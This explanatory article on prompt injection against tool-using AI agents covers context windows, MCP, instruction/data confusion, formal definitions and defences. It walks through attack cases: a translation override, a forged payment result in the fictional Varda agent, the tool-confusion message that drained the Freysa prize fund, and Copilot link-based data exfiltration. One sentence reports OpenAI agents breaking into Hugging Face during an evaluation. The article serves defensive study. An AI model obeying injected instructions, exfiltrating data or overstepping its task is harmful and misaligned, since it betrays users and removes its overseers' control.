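# Prompt injection as a way into connected AI systems and the systems they reach

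## How AI systems are connected to other systems

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The attacker gets the model to follow instructions not authorised by the party entitled to instruct it. The term dates from 2022, when most such software only wrote text for one person at a time, and an attacker who took control of it could do little more than make it write something embarrassing.

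OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes current AI products as taking in content from many sources, including the open internet. They can also read a user's data in other applications and act there on the user's behalf. An attacker who steers such a product gains some control over the connected mail account, file store or code repository.

### An office assistant

A fictional firm gives every employee an AI office assistant. The assistant reads the employee's mail, searches the firm's shared files, sends mail, and opens tickets in the system where staff log faults and tasks. It can run short programs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the firm's other machines. It has an access token, a secret string that works much like a password, for the firm's source code repository. It also saves notes for later sessions.

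| Connection | What the assistant can read | What it can change | Whose authority it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | The employee's mailbox, including mail from strangers | Sends mail to any address | The employee's |
| Shared files | Every document the employee may open | Nothing | The employee's |
| Ticket system | Existing tickets, some with text from customers | Opens new tickets | A service account that the firm set up for the assistant |
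| Sandbox | Files that the assistant copies in | Files inside the sandbox | The sandbox's own restricted account |
| Code repository | The firm's source code | Adds and edits code | The firm's, through the access token |
| Saved notes | Notes from earlier sessions | Adds and rewrites notes | The assistant's own storage |

The authority differs from row to row. A file search can return anything the employee could open, including documents they forgot years ago. Emails the assistant sends arrive as emails from the employee. The repository token belongs to the firm, so it gives access to the same code whether a senior engineer or a temporary receptionist is using the assistant.

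### What the model has before it

A language model works from its training and its context window, which is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. The office assistant can answer questions about the morning's mail because ordinary software has copied the mail into that window.

Developers measure the window in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, which are unrelated to the access token above. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the largest windows hold a million tokens, which Anthropic compares to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The window holds the conversation so far, any images and documents, the descriptions of available tools and everything those tools have returned. It also holds the system prompt, the standing text in which a developer or operator sets out the model's task and rules. The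 system prompt normally loads first, out of the user's sight. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a session with the coding agent Claude Code, it takes up 4,200 tokens of a 200,000-token window. The office assistant's system prompt might name the firm, set the tone of replies and forbid any discussion of salaries.

Even a context window of a million tokens cannot hold a firm's whole archive, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. Developers therefore use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and copies only those into the window. The software often compares numerical representations of meaning, so a passage can match without sharing any words with the question. It can come from a document that the employee making the request has never opened or does not know exists. This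 means anyone who can save a file to a shared folder that the software searches has some chance of getting text into the model's context window.

Long-term memory similarly connects one session to later ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps a file of notes from previous sessions, such as commands that worked and mistakes to avoid, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, at the start of a new session. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that an attacker's text can enter memory in one session and take effect in another, weeks later. The first event looks like a normal write and the second like a normal read, and neither session's record contains both.

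### From a sentence to an action

A model on its own can only output text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The model can then output a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything itself. The application, which is ordinary software, extracts the inputs, performs the operation, such as a database query or file write, and adds the result to the model's context window as text.

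After each result, the application sends the model the whole record again: the original messages, the model's last output and the new result. The model may respond with another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. An agent is a language model that software runs in this kind of loop so that it can call tools, receive the results and choose the next step. Anthropic estimates that a question about which files are in a folder might take two or three turns, while reworking one module of a program can take dozens of tool calls.

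The company that supplies the model sometimes runs the tools as well. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches, page fetches and some code on its own servers. These calls have usually finished by the time the customer's application receives the reply, so the application cannot inspect them before they run.

For everything else, somebody has to write the software that joins the model to other systems, such as mail or ticket systems. A growing share of this software follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these connections that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. In July 2026 the project behind it, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Automated build systems download the same package many times, so that figure is better evidence of how routine the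 protocol has become than of how many firms use it.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, here the office assistant. A tool server offers tools and may also offer data sources and ready-made prompt templates. The host creates one client for each server to manage the connection. A server may run on the employee's own computer or on a remote machine that another company operates. The host retrieves the list of tools from every server and combines the lists into one catalogue for the model. Whoever wrote a server also supplies the descriptions of its tools, and the server can change its list while the assistant is in use.

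Suppose an employee types: "Answer Tuesday's mail from the paper supplier, and open a ticket if the delivery will be late."

1. The application sends the model the system prompt, the saved notes, the tool catalogue and the employee's sentence.
2. The model outputs a call to the mail-search tool, with the supplier's name and Tuesday's date as inputs.
3. The application passes the call to the mail tool server, which runs the search under the employee's authority and returns the supplier's message.
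4. The application adds that message to the record and sends everything back to the model.
5. The message gives a delivery date a week later than the one in the order. The model outputs a call to open a ticket, and the ticket server returns a ticket number.
6. The model outputs a call to send a reply, and the mail tool server sends it from the employee's address.
7. The model outputs a short summary for the employee with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

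In step 4, the supplier's words entered the same context window as the system prompt and the employee's request, and in step 5 they determined what the assistant did. The employee wanted this, because the assistant could not have opened the ticket without letting the email's content affect its actions. A hostile message arrives by the same path, and the model has no reliable way to treat some text as instructions and other text only as information.

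According to Chu, an agent should give the developer's instructions the highest priority, followed by those of the operator (here the firm), then the user's, and finally text from the environment, such as mail and web pages. Chu says most agents treat text from the environment as though it ranked much higher. Chu calls this principal trust inversion and considers it the source of every attack on tool use in a survey of 116 papers. One person classified those papers and no second reader checked the classification, so "every" is better read as a strong pattern.

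A person can review an action proposed by the model before it is carried out. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a human *should* always be able to refuse a tool call, and applications should ask for confirmation of operations. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, and the protocol leaves the interface design to the developer. The firm could require the employee's approval before step 6, or let all seven steps run unattended.

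### Security terms

Some terms come from ordinary computer security. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger, according to the first definition in the glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency. A CVE number is the unique identifier that the CVE Program, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, assigns to one vulnerability so that different parties can discuss and share information about the same flaw (CVE Program, *Terminology*). A credential is whatever a person or program presents to prove its identity or its right to enter, such as a password or the assistant's repository token. A privilege is permission to do a particular thing on a system, such as adding code to the repository. A trust boundary is where data or requests pass between parts of a system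 that deserve different degrees of trust, as when a stranger's mail enters the context window. A foothold is a compromised component from which an attacker can reach further systems.

A confused deputy, a term from the same tradition, is a program with privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. The office assistant could become one because it can open files and send mail that the paper supplier cannot. David C, who directs platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple upper limit on the damage in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He advises developers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker were given the tools directly. For the office assistant, the table above is then a list of what a stranger could do, before counting anything reachable beyond those connections.

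### What an attacker may control and want

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker controls, knows and wants. Chu's has four dimensions, and the attacker's position matters most here. An external attacker has no account at the firm and can only place text where the assistant may read it, such as in an email, a web page or a customer's ticket. A semi-trusted attacker has legitimate but limited access and can type into the chat box. A supply-chain attacker controls a component that the firm installs, such as a tool server or the model file itself. None of them needs to start with an employee's password or the ability to edit the system prompt.

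Chu also distinguishes attackers by knowledge, which ranges from seeing only inputs and outputs to being able to inspect the model's internals, and by persistence, which ranges from a single attempt to a long campaign. An outsider who sends one email and never sees the result has to guess which tools the assistant has, while a dishonest employee can ask the assistant, watch what happens and try again.

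The fourth dimension is the attacker's goal, which Chu divides in the traditional way into confidentiality (extracting private data), integrity (altering what the agent does) and availability (disrupting its work). Attackers seldom think in those categories. At the fictional firm, they might want data, such as contracts or source code, or money, which an email with altered bank details could bring in. They might also want to run their own code, in the sandbox or preferably outside it, or to gain further access, most obviously by obtaining the repository token. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to deal with the overnight email and one of the messages misleads the model into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker.

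An outsider hijacking an agent in this way is a different problem from an agent overstepping its task unprompted. OpenAI's agents did the latter in July 2026, when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

An attacker has four routes into a system like the office assistant:

- Direct prompt injection, in which the attacker talks to the assistant through its own input. A temporary worker might type a request designed to make it hand over source code that the worker has no right to see.
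- Indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content that the assistant reads while working for someone else, such as the supplier's mail or a file in the shared folder.
- Software flaws, in which the attacker exploits an ordinary programming or configuration error in the application, the sandbox or a tool server. The model need not be fooled at all. A tool server that fails to check its inputs may run an attacker's command whatever the system prompt forbids.
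- Supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with something the firm trusts and installs, such as a software package, a model file or a plug-in.

One attack can use several of these routes. Chu describes a malicious tool server that looks legitimate to the agent and hides instructions in its tool descriptions. This is a supply-chain attack because the firm installs the server as a trusted component. The server then places the injection in the context window through the tool catalogue, before any outsider has sent an email.

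## Why language models do not separate instructions from data

The first public demonstration of prompt injection used a translation task. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and produce a joke phrase, and GPT-3 produced the phrase. It did so again after Goodside added a long warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not fall for them.

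A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases.

Goodside was the first to publish the problem, but probably not the first to find it. In *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, released in September 2022, the security company Preamble says it reported the same weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and suggested mitigations on 19 May. Selvi (2022) gives the same order of events in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article for the security consultancy NCC Group, and names Jon Cefalu as the person who made the report. This is weak confirmation, because Selvi cites Preamble's own page for the May date.

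### One sequence of tokens

In 2022, a developer could sell translations by writing one instruction for GPT-3 and having a program add each customer's text to the end. GPT-3 received the combined text as a single sequence of tokens and predicted what came next. Nothing in that sequence marked which part the developer had written and which part the customer had written.

Selvi tried six wordings of Goodside's attack on GPT-3. The four that contained the word "translate" worked, and the model translated the other two into French. He suspected that an attack had to connect somehow with the words of the original instruction. He also showed that a pattern in the input can take over a prompt even when the input contains no command. The developer's prompt was just the label "English:", a space for the customer's sentence, and the label "Spanish:" for the model to complete. Selvi's input added a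 few examples in which the output repeated the input, and GPT-3 began to echo text instead of translating it.

Current applications insert markers into the sequence to label the system prompt, the user's words, tool results and the model's own reasoning. The application controls these markers, so an outsider who writes an email cannot normally forge them. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the markers have less effect inside a model than intended. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activity, to detect which markers surrounded a passage. The training passages differed only in their markers, so the probe could not rely on wording.

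Ye and colleagues then took a conversation about gardening that included some of the model's own reasoning, and labelled all of it as the user's words. The probe still gave the reasoning an average 85% probability of being the model's reasoning, the same as with correct labels, and only 2% of being user text. This was a case study of one conversation in one open model, gpt-oss-20b, and a probe's output is not the same as behaviour. But in a larger test of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe registered the least confusion about who was speaking, and 70% where it registered the most.

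### Why the database fix does not carry over

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written login page builds its command by pasting the username between two quotation marks. If an attacker enters a username that contains a quotation mark, that mark ends the name early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. In Willison's example, the injected command deletes the whole table of users.

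The standard remedy is a parameterised query:

`select * from users where username = ?`

The program sends this template and the username separately. The database takes the command's structure only from the template and treats whatever fills the question mark as a value to look up. If a username contains a deletion command, the database searches for a user with that name and finds none, so the deletion never runs, even if nobody recognises the attack.

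Willison wanted GPT-3 to take the instruction in one input and the data in others. A reader told him that an OpenAI model already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that injection still worked through the input field. Separate fields do little if the model processes their contents in the same way. Within four days of naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he considered separate inputs extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on existing model architectures.

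David C of the National Cyber Security Centre explains that a database engine executes instructions and stores data, so a developer can enforce the distinction between them, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He warns against taking comfort from the decline of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, and is now rare because developers adopted a real fix.

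### A formal definition

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gave a definition of prompt injection that much later work uses. A user wants an application to perform a *target task*, which consists of an instruction *s* and data *x*. The application returns the model's output, f(s ⊕ x), where ⊕ means putting one string after another. An attacker replaces *x* with *x′*, which combines the original data with the instruction and data of an *injected task*. The attack succeeds if f(s ⊕ x′) accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

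Liu and colleagues use a hiring tool as their running example. The target task is to decide from a résumé whether an applicant has three years' experience with a particular piece of software. The applicant adds a line to the résumé that makes the model print "yes" regardless of the applicant's experience. The threat model assumes that the applicant controls the résumé but cannot change the hiring manager's question.

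The definition's main advantage is that a tester can count successful attacks by checking which task the model performed. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, still uses these terms to divide defences into those that keep the model on the target task and those that detect an injected prompt. But the definition only works once someone has decided which text is the instruction and which is the data.

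### Who was entitled to instruct?

Suppose an employee tells the office assistant, "Do what Priya asks in her email," and Priya has asked for a ticket about a broken printer. The assistant should open the ticket. The email is outside text and contains an instruction, but the employee has authorised the assistant to follow it.

Suppose Priya's email also asks the assistant to confirm a contract with an outside firm. The employee may not have meant to authorise that. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) built 100 scenarios of this kind, each combining an authorised internal task with an unapproved message to an outsider. None involved an attacker. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message 65% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for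 the other two models.

A code repository often contains a file of instructions that coding agents are meant to follow, such as how to run the tests. If an outsider slips a line into this file, that line is an injection, even though it is in the right file and phrased exactly like the lines around it. When a developer downloads a stranger's repository and starts an agent inside it, it is less clear whether the developer has authorised the stranger's instructions or only asked for help with the code, and the text of the file cannot settle this.

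In a scan of the web reported in April 2026, Google found that some site owners had written instructions for AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries. One example, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, was to tell users to check the facts for themselves. Preamble itself asks AI readers, in a file it publishes for them, to cite page titles and addresses when summarising. Google counts such guidance as prompt injection but considers it benign.

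A site owner has no authority over a user's assistant, even when the instruction on the page is one most users would not object to, such as adding a reminder to check facts. The assistant can use the page as information and add the reminder because it helps the user. If it adds the reminder merely because the page contained an instruction, it would presumably add an advertisement too.

Whether an instruction counts as injection therefore depends on who was entitled to instruct the model and what they authorised. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for its models, gives each instruction an authority level based on its source.

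Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 4,200 pairs of business emails. One email in each pair contained a claim that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply. The other was identical except that an ordinary request or remark replaced that clause. Two of Meta's injection classifiers could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing would score 0.5. The test was somewhat unfair because the classifiers saw only the email, and whether a reply was appropriate depended on what the user had asked for.

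When the user asked only for a summary, the models should not have replied to any emails. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, replied to about half of them. A version that researchers had trained to resist injection replied to between 85% and 88%. The training may have taught it to ignore suspicious phrases without teaching it to stay within the limits of the user's request.

### Three ways to frame the problem

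Because wording is a poor guide, several security researchers have looked for a better comparison than SQL injection. David C compares a language model to a confused deputy. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" and will remain one. It is then more useful to ask what the model has the power to do. He recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the office assistant would lose its access to the source code while reading a stranger's mail.

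The rule is simple, and developers can apply it without predicting attacks. But a strict version also blocks legitimate work. The paper supplier has no right to open tickets at the firm, so under that version the assistant could not open one after reading the supplier's email, even though the employee wanted it to.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares prompt injection to social engineering, the practice of deceiving staff instead of breaking into machines. Early attackers could plant a blunt instruction in a Wikipedia article, but more recent ones write like colleagues. One attack, reported by outside researchers in 2025, was written as a friendly follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. In testing with one user request, it worked half the time. OpenAI says that filters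 usually miss such fully developed attacks because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Firms have long known that a customer service clerk who can grant refunds will sometimes believe a false story, so they cap the refunds and flag odd ones. OpenAI proposes the same approach for agents, and comparing an agent to a clerk explains the paired emails better than comparing the attack to malicious code. But an assistant is easier to exploit than a clerk, who can telephone the supplier and will remember last week's fraud. An attacker who finds a story that works on one copy of an assistant can also try it on thousands of others.

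In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) prefer to compare prompt injection to malware rather than to SQL injection. They argue that SQL injection mostly harms the database, whereas prompt injection can cause damage through anything the application has permission to do. They treat injection as only the entry point of a longer attack that may persist in memory or spread. Of 36 studies and incidents, they count at least 21 that passed through four or more of their seven attack stages, although they give the number as 15 in their introduction.

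This framing is most useful for connected agents, because a defender who fails to stop the injection can still stop the attack at several later points. It is of little use to the hiring manager, who suffers the whole loss when the model prints "yes". Malware also runs predictably on a machine that supports it, while Brodt and colleagues themselves list the outcome of prompt injection as non-deterministic.

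### Can anyone fix it completely?

*Caging the Agents*, a design for AI agents in healthcare, puts the pessimistic view bluntly: *Caging the Agents* (2026) calls prompt injection "a structural feature, not a fixable bug". David C says more cautiously that developers may never totally mitigate it. The argument behind such claims has five steps:

1. Instructions and outside text reach the model in one sequence, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them.
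2. Outside text has to affect what the model does, or the assistant is useless.
3. The only thing that stops the model from obeying outside text is therefore a judgement that it learned in training.
4. Attackers can write endless variations, while training and testing cover a finite number.
5. Some false messages look exactly like true ones, given everything the model has to go on.

If all this is right, nobody can guarantee that a model will never follow an unauthorised instruction.

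In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) derive a mathematical limit on how well any method could tell trusted from untrusted text by examining a model's internal representations. If both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sets of representations have the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible method would mislabel 1% of cases.

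Some overlap is certain for isolated words, because "the" starts out as the same list of numbers in a system prompt and in an email. But a model also works with words in context, where Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. A model could in principle keep perfect track of the markers around each passage, though experiments by Ye and colleagues are evidence that the models they tested do not.

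The theorem also concerns something narrower than injection. Pant and colleagues require a model to make the same security decisions about two texts with the same meaning, however an attacker encodes them. A model that obeyed every malicious email in every encoding would meet this requirement. Their result is better read as a reason to doubt guarantees from training than as proof that every model must be vulnerable to attack.

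#### Separate channels for data

The most direct response is to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model. Preamble says in *5 Years of Defending AI* that it designed a scheme with "trusted" and "untrusted" tokens in its early days. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds and tests a similar scheme. A model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed amount, so the word "delete" in an email enters the model as different numbers from "delete" in the system prompt. The application decides which tokens to rotate, and an attacker cannot change that by what they type.

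Zverev and colleagues compared ASIDE with ordinary versions of the same small open models, which received markers and a prompt explaining which text was data. With ASIDE, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injection tests and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder set. They trained the models without examples of attacks, so these figures probably understate what the design could achieve. But a rotated token still goes through the same computation as the instructions, so the rotation reliably marks text as data without guaranteeing that the model will treat it as data.

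Someone must also assign the labels in advance. This is easy for a mail program that treats every email as data, but hard for an assistant whose user has just said "do what this email asks". Even with a perfect boundary, hostile data can corrupt an action through the values that the agent passes to a tool, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes. If the supplier lies about the delivery date, the assistant will put a false date in the ticket even though it followed only the employee's instructions.

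#### Trained priorities

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, which helps. In an agent test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one model. Adding fabricated reasoning in the target model's style raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In a related test, changing the style of such reasoning but not its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The models had evidently learned to resist familiar attacks but not to check where a text came from.

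Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian saw a similar sharp drop in Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance to prompt injection. Their original emails led the model to send an unauthorised reply in fewer than 1% of cases. They then had a second copy of the model act as the attacker and revise the emails over repeated attempts. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, most often by forging an earlier message from the user.

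These results support the claim that finite training leaves gaps, but they do not show that the gaps must stay this large. A model that failed once in a billion attempts would still offer no guarantee, though that failure rate would be acceptable for many purposes.

#### People are deceived too

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian develop the last step of the argument, about false messages that look true, most carefully. Suppose an agent could receive the same email, saying that the department head has approved a refund, in two situations. In one the head approved it, and in the other an attacker invented the approval. If the agent cannot tell the situations apart, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. The attack then succeeds with probability *p* and the agent wrongly blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*, so lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount.

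This reasoning is not specific to language models, since a human clerk with the same email and no telephone would face the same choice. The clerk would need more evidence to resolve it, and an agent can sometimes get that evidence by asking the user or checking a cryptographic signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show that these indistinguishable pairs will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. They expect the pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

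People can be fooled too, so an assistant need not be impossible to fool before a firm can use it. OpenAI even expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person. But human gullibility is a poor reason to give today's assistants an employee's full powers, since firms do not rely on an employee's judgement alone either.

#### A fallible model in a secure system

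Developers can still build a secure system around a model that offers no guarantee itself. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which separate software, outside the model's control, decides whether an action may go ahead. If the office assistant's mail server blocks every address outside the firm, no email can create an exception, because the server's check does not depend on the model. That guarantee covers only outside addresses, so an attacker may still get the assistant to send a misleading message to a colleague.

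Good rules for constraining agents are hard to write. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security organisation OWASP, called injection an unsolved architectural problem at a conference in June 2026 and urged firms to limit what a hijacked agent can do. But he also warned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), that lists of permitted commands had made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attackers needed.

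## Direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user of the system, like the temporary worker who tried to get source code out of the office assistant. The attacker needs no access beyond the chat box, which anyone can use if the chatbot is public.

### Injection and jailbreak

Some writers, including Collard (2026) in *Beware the poisoned prompt*, treat direct injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do something its developer trained it to refuse or its operator told it to refuse. The two often coincide, but each can happen without the other.

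A user might tell an elaborate story to get a chatbot with no tools to explain how to make an illegal drug. This jailbreak affects no other system, so any harm depends on what the user does with the answer. Brodt and colleagues consider the security impact of early attacks like this limited, because people could generally find the same information elsewhere. That reasoning weakens as models become able to help with things that are hard to look up.

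The temporary worker might claim to be covering for a sick engineer and ask the office assistant for the file that calculates customer discounts. The assistant fetches code for engineers all day, and no developer trains a model to refuse such requests. The assistant uses the firm's token, so the repository returns the file. The worker has carried out an injection without a jailbreak. Brodt and colleagues note that getting an instruction into the context window may be enough when the model would carry it out anyway. If the firm's system prompt had reserved source code for engineers, persuading the assistant to fetch the file would also have been a jailbreak.

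Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection. He defines jailbreaking as attacking the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as attacking an application by joining untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). NIST's January 2024 classification of attacks put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison calls a mistake.

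Almost every commercial chatbot adds a system prompt to what the user types, so the requirement that trusted and untrusted text be joined excludes few cases in practice. It is more useful to classify an attack by its target. The drug question targets limits that the model's developer set for everyone, while the worker's request targets the firm's control over its own code.

### When the assistant has more authority than the user

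An employee gains little by tricking an assistant that can only read that employee's mail, because the employee can already read it. Tricking an assistant is useful when it can do something its user cannot. With the office assistant, the temporary worker's best target is therefore the code repository.

Public customer-service agents often have more access than the people using them. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* gives the example of an attacker who tells a support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, query private data stores and send emails. The attacker may be an anonymous visitor, while the chatbot has an account on the company's internal systems. Workplace agents that many employees share have the same problem if they run under one account with the combined permissions of all their users.

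Agents that control money offer attackers the most obvious reward. Collard recalls a user manipulating a car dealership's chatbot into selling a luxury car for one dollar. A chatbot's agreement is only text until another system acts on it, so the same trick is far more serious when the agent can issue the sales contract itself.

### Learning the tools and the rules

Amit (2026), a researcher at the internet security company Akamai, writes in *From Recon to Free Flights* that bluntly telling an agent to ignore its rules seldom works. Amit says the strongest attacks begin with reconnaissance to learn what the system normally does, after which the attacker writes a request that resembles a normal one.

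Much of this reconnaissance consists of asking chatbots about themselves. Akamai asked chatbots on more than 170 public websites simple questions. Questions about what the chatbot could do succeeded 85% of the time, and questions about what it had to refuse succeeded 40% of the time. When Akamai asked whether they could search documents or a knowledge base, the chatbots answered 54% of the time, and every answer was yes.

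The figures for tools need more careful reading because Akamai counted a plain "no" as a success. Chatbots answered its question about tools in 45% of the replies it reviewed, but only 24% of those answers said the chatbot had any, or about 11% of all the replies reviewed. A chatbot can also describe its own tools wrongly. But Akamai asked each question only once and used no tricks, so a persistent attacker would probably learn more. *Interrogators* (2025), published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, automated the questioning. In the best case, its software found every tool of a deliberately vulnerable test agent.

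An attacker can work out an agent's rules from its refusals. If the agent says it can't give a refund because the booking hasn't been cancelled, the attacker learns which condition to fake. The agent may also explain the whole procedure when asked, as an honest customer would want.

### An unpaid flight

Amit follows these stages to a theft from Varda, a fictional travel agent. Varda can search for and book flights, process and refund payments, and send email. It normally finds a flight, takes payment and then issues the booking. Its system prompt forbids confirming a booking without a successful payment on record. The booking tool also requires a transaction number from the payment tool.

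1. By asking about procedures and attempting borderline requests, the attacker reconstructs the rule about payment.
2. The attacker learns which tools Varda has and finds that the booking tool needs a transaction number.
3. The attacker learns what a successful payment result looks like.
4. The attacker puts a forged payment result into the conversation, along with messages that appear to come from Varda.
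5. Varda takes the payment as done and calls the booking tool with the invented transaction number.
6. The booking tool accepts the number and issues the ticket.

Varda tried to follow its rule throughout. It was supposed to check for a payment, and its context window contained text that looked like one. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, models identified the speaker partly by the style of the text, which helps explain why a forged result can pass for a real one.

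The theft succeeds because the booking tool never checks the transaction number against the payment records. Amit recommends that the software behind each tool validate its input, for example by confirming that a transaction exists in the database. That check alone would be weak, since a customer could supply the real transaction number from an older, cheaper booking. The tool should also confirm that the payment came from this customer, covers this fare and has not already paid for another ticket.

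Because Varda is fictional, the scenario shows how such an attack could work, but not how often it would succeed against real travel agents.

### The Freysa game

In November 2024, the developers of Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency prize fund, invited people to try to talk it into sending them the money. They had told it that sending the money meant failing "regardless of anything that is said", and that this rule could never change. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message cost $10 and that the price rose by 0.78% with each message, up to a cap of $4,500. The prize fund received 70% of the fees.

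In all, 195 players sent 482 messages, the last of which won $47,316.05. One player claimed to be a security auditor, and another argued that paying out would build trust between humans and machines.

Freysa had one function for approving transfers and another for rejecting them. The winning message imitated the start of a new session with administrator access and told the model to output only a function call, which left no room for a refusal in words. It then redefined the approval function as the one for accepting money into the fund and offered a contribution of $100. Freysa called the function to accept the contribution, but the software still treated the call as approval of a transfer and paid the player.

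The message left Freysa's rule in place but changed how the model interpreted the function, so a more sternly worded rule would have helped little. Brodt and colleagues classify the method as "tool confusion".

Willison points out in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could inspect the system prompt and source code, so players could skip the reconnaissance. He considers the game a better test than challenges that rely on a hidden prompt. The owners had invited people to win, so the game is poor evidence about theft in ordinary use. But the attackers failed 481 times out of 482, which shows how little a low success rate protects an agent when one success empties the account. Players also won the later games, bringing their total to more than $80,000, according to The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans*.

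Unlike Varda's booking tool, Freysa's payment function had no record to check against. The rules of the game made the model's decision the only condition for payment. A firm that pays refunds or invoices usually has an order or a contract to check, and it should take care not to let the model's decision alone trigger a payment.

### When the user is the victim

The security company Varonis found a case that is harder to classify. Microsoft's Copilot assistant accepted prompts in web addresses, as many AI products do. When someone opened such a link, Copilot ran the prompt as though they had typed and submitted it. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes how an attacker could send a victim a link to Microsoft's real website with a malicious prompt inside. A single click ran the prompt in the victim's signed-in session.

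The prompt made Copilot put personal details into a web request to the attacker's server. Copilot's safeguard removed sensitive data from only the first request, so a repeated request still contained it. The server then replied with further instructions, each of which could depend on what Copilot had already revealed.

Reprompt affected the personal version of Copilot but not Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported it in August 2025, Microsoft patched it in January 2026, and Varonis later demonstrated the same one-click pattern against Copilot's enterprise search. The pattern reappeared in the personal version as CoSnitch, which Microsoft fixed on 18 August 2026. Notebookcheck reports that in the CoSnitch attack, Copilot searched the victim's connected inbox, calendar and cloud drive.

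A user can also unknowingly enter an attacker's instructions. For example, an employee might copy a prompt for tidying an inbox from a website and paste it into the office assistant without noticing a line about forwarding invoices to a stranger.

| Case | Who entered the text | Whose authority the assistant used | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varda | The customer | The travel company's | The customer |
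| Freysa | A player | The game's | The player |
| Reprompt | Nobody; the link supplied it | The victim's | An outsider |
| Pasted prompt | The victim | The victim's | An outsider |

If we classify attacks by who typed the prompt, the pasted prompt belongs with Varda, even though the employee is harmed, and Reprompt has no clear place. If we classify them by who benefits, both the pasted prompt and Reprompt belong with indirect injection. Brodt and colleagues make a similar distinction, treating the user as the attacker in a direct injection and the victim in an indirect one.

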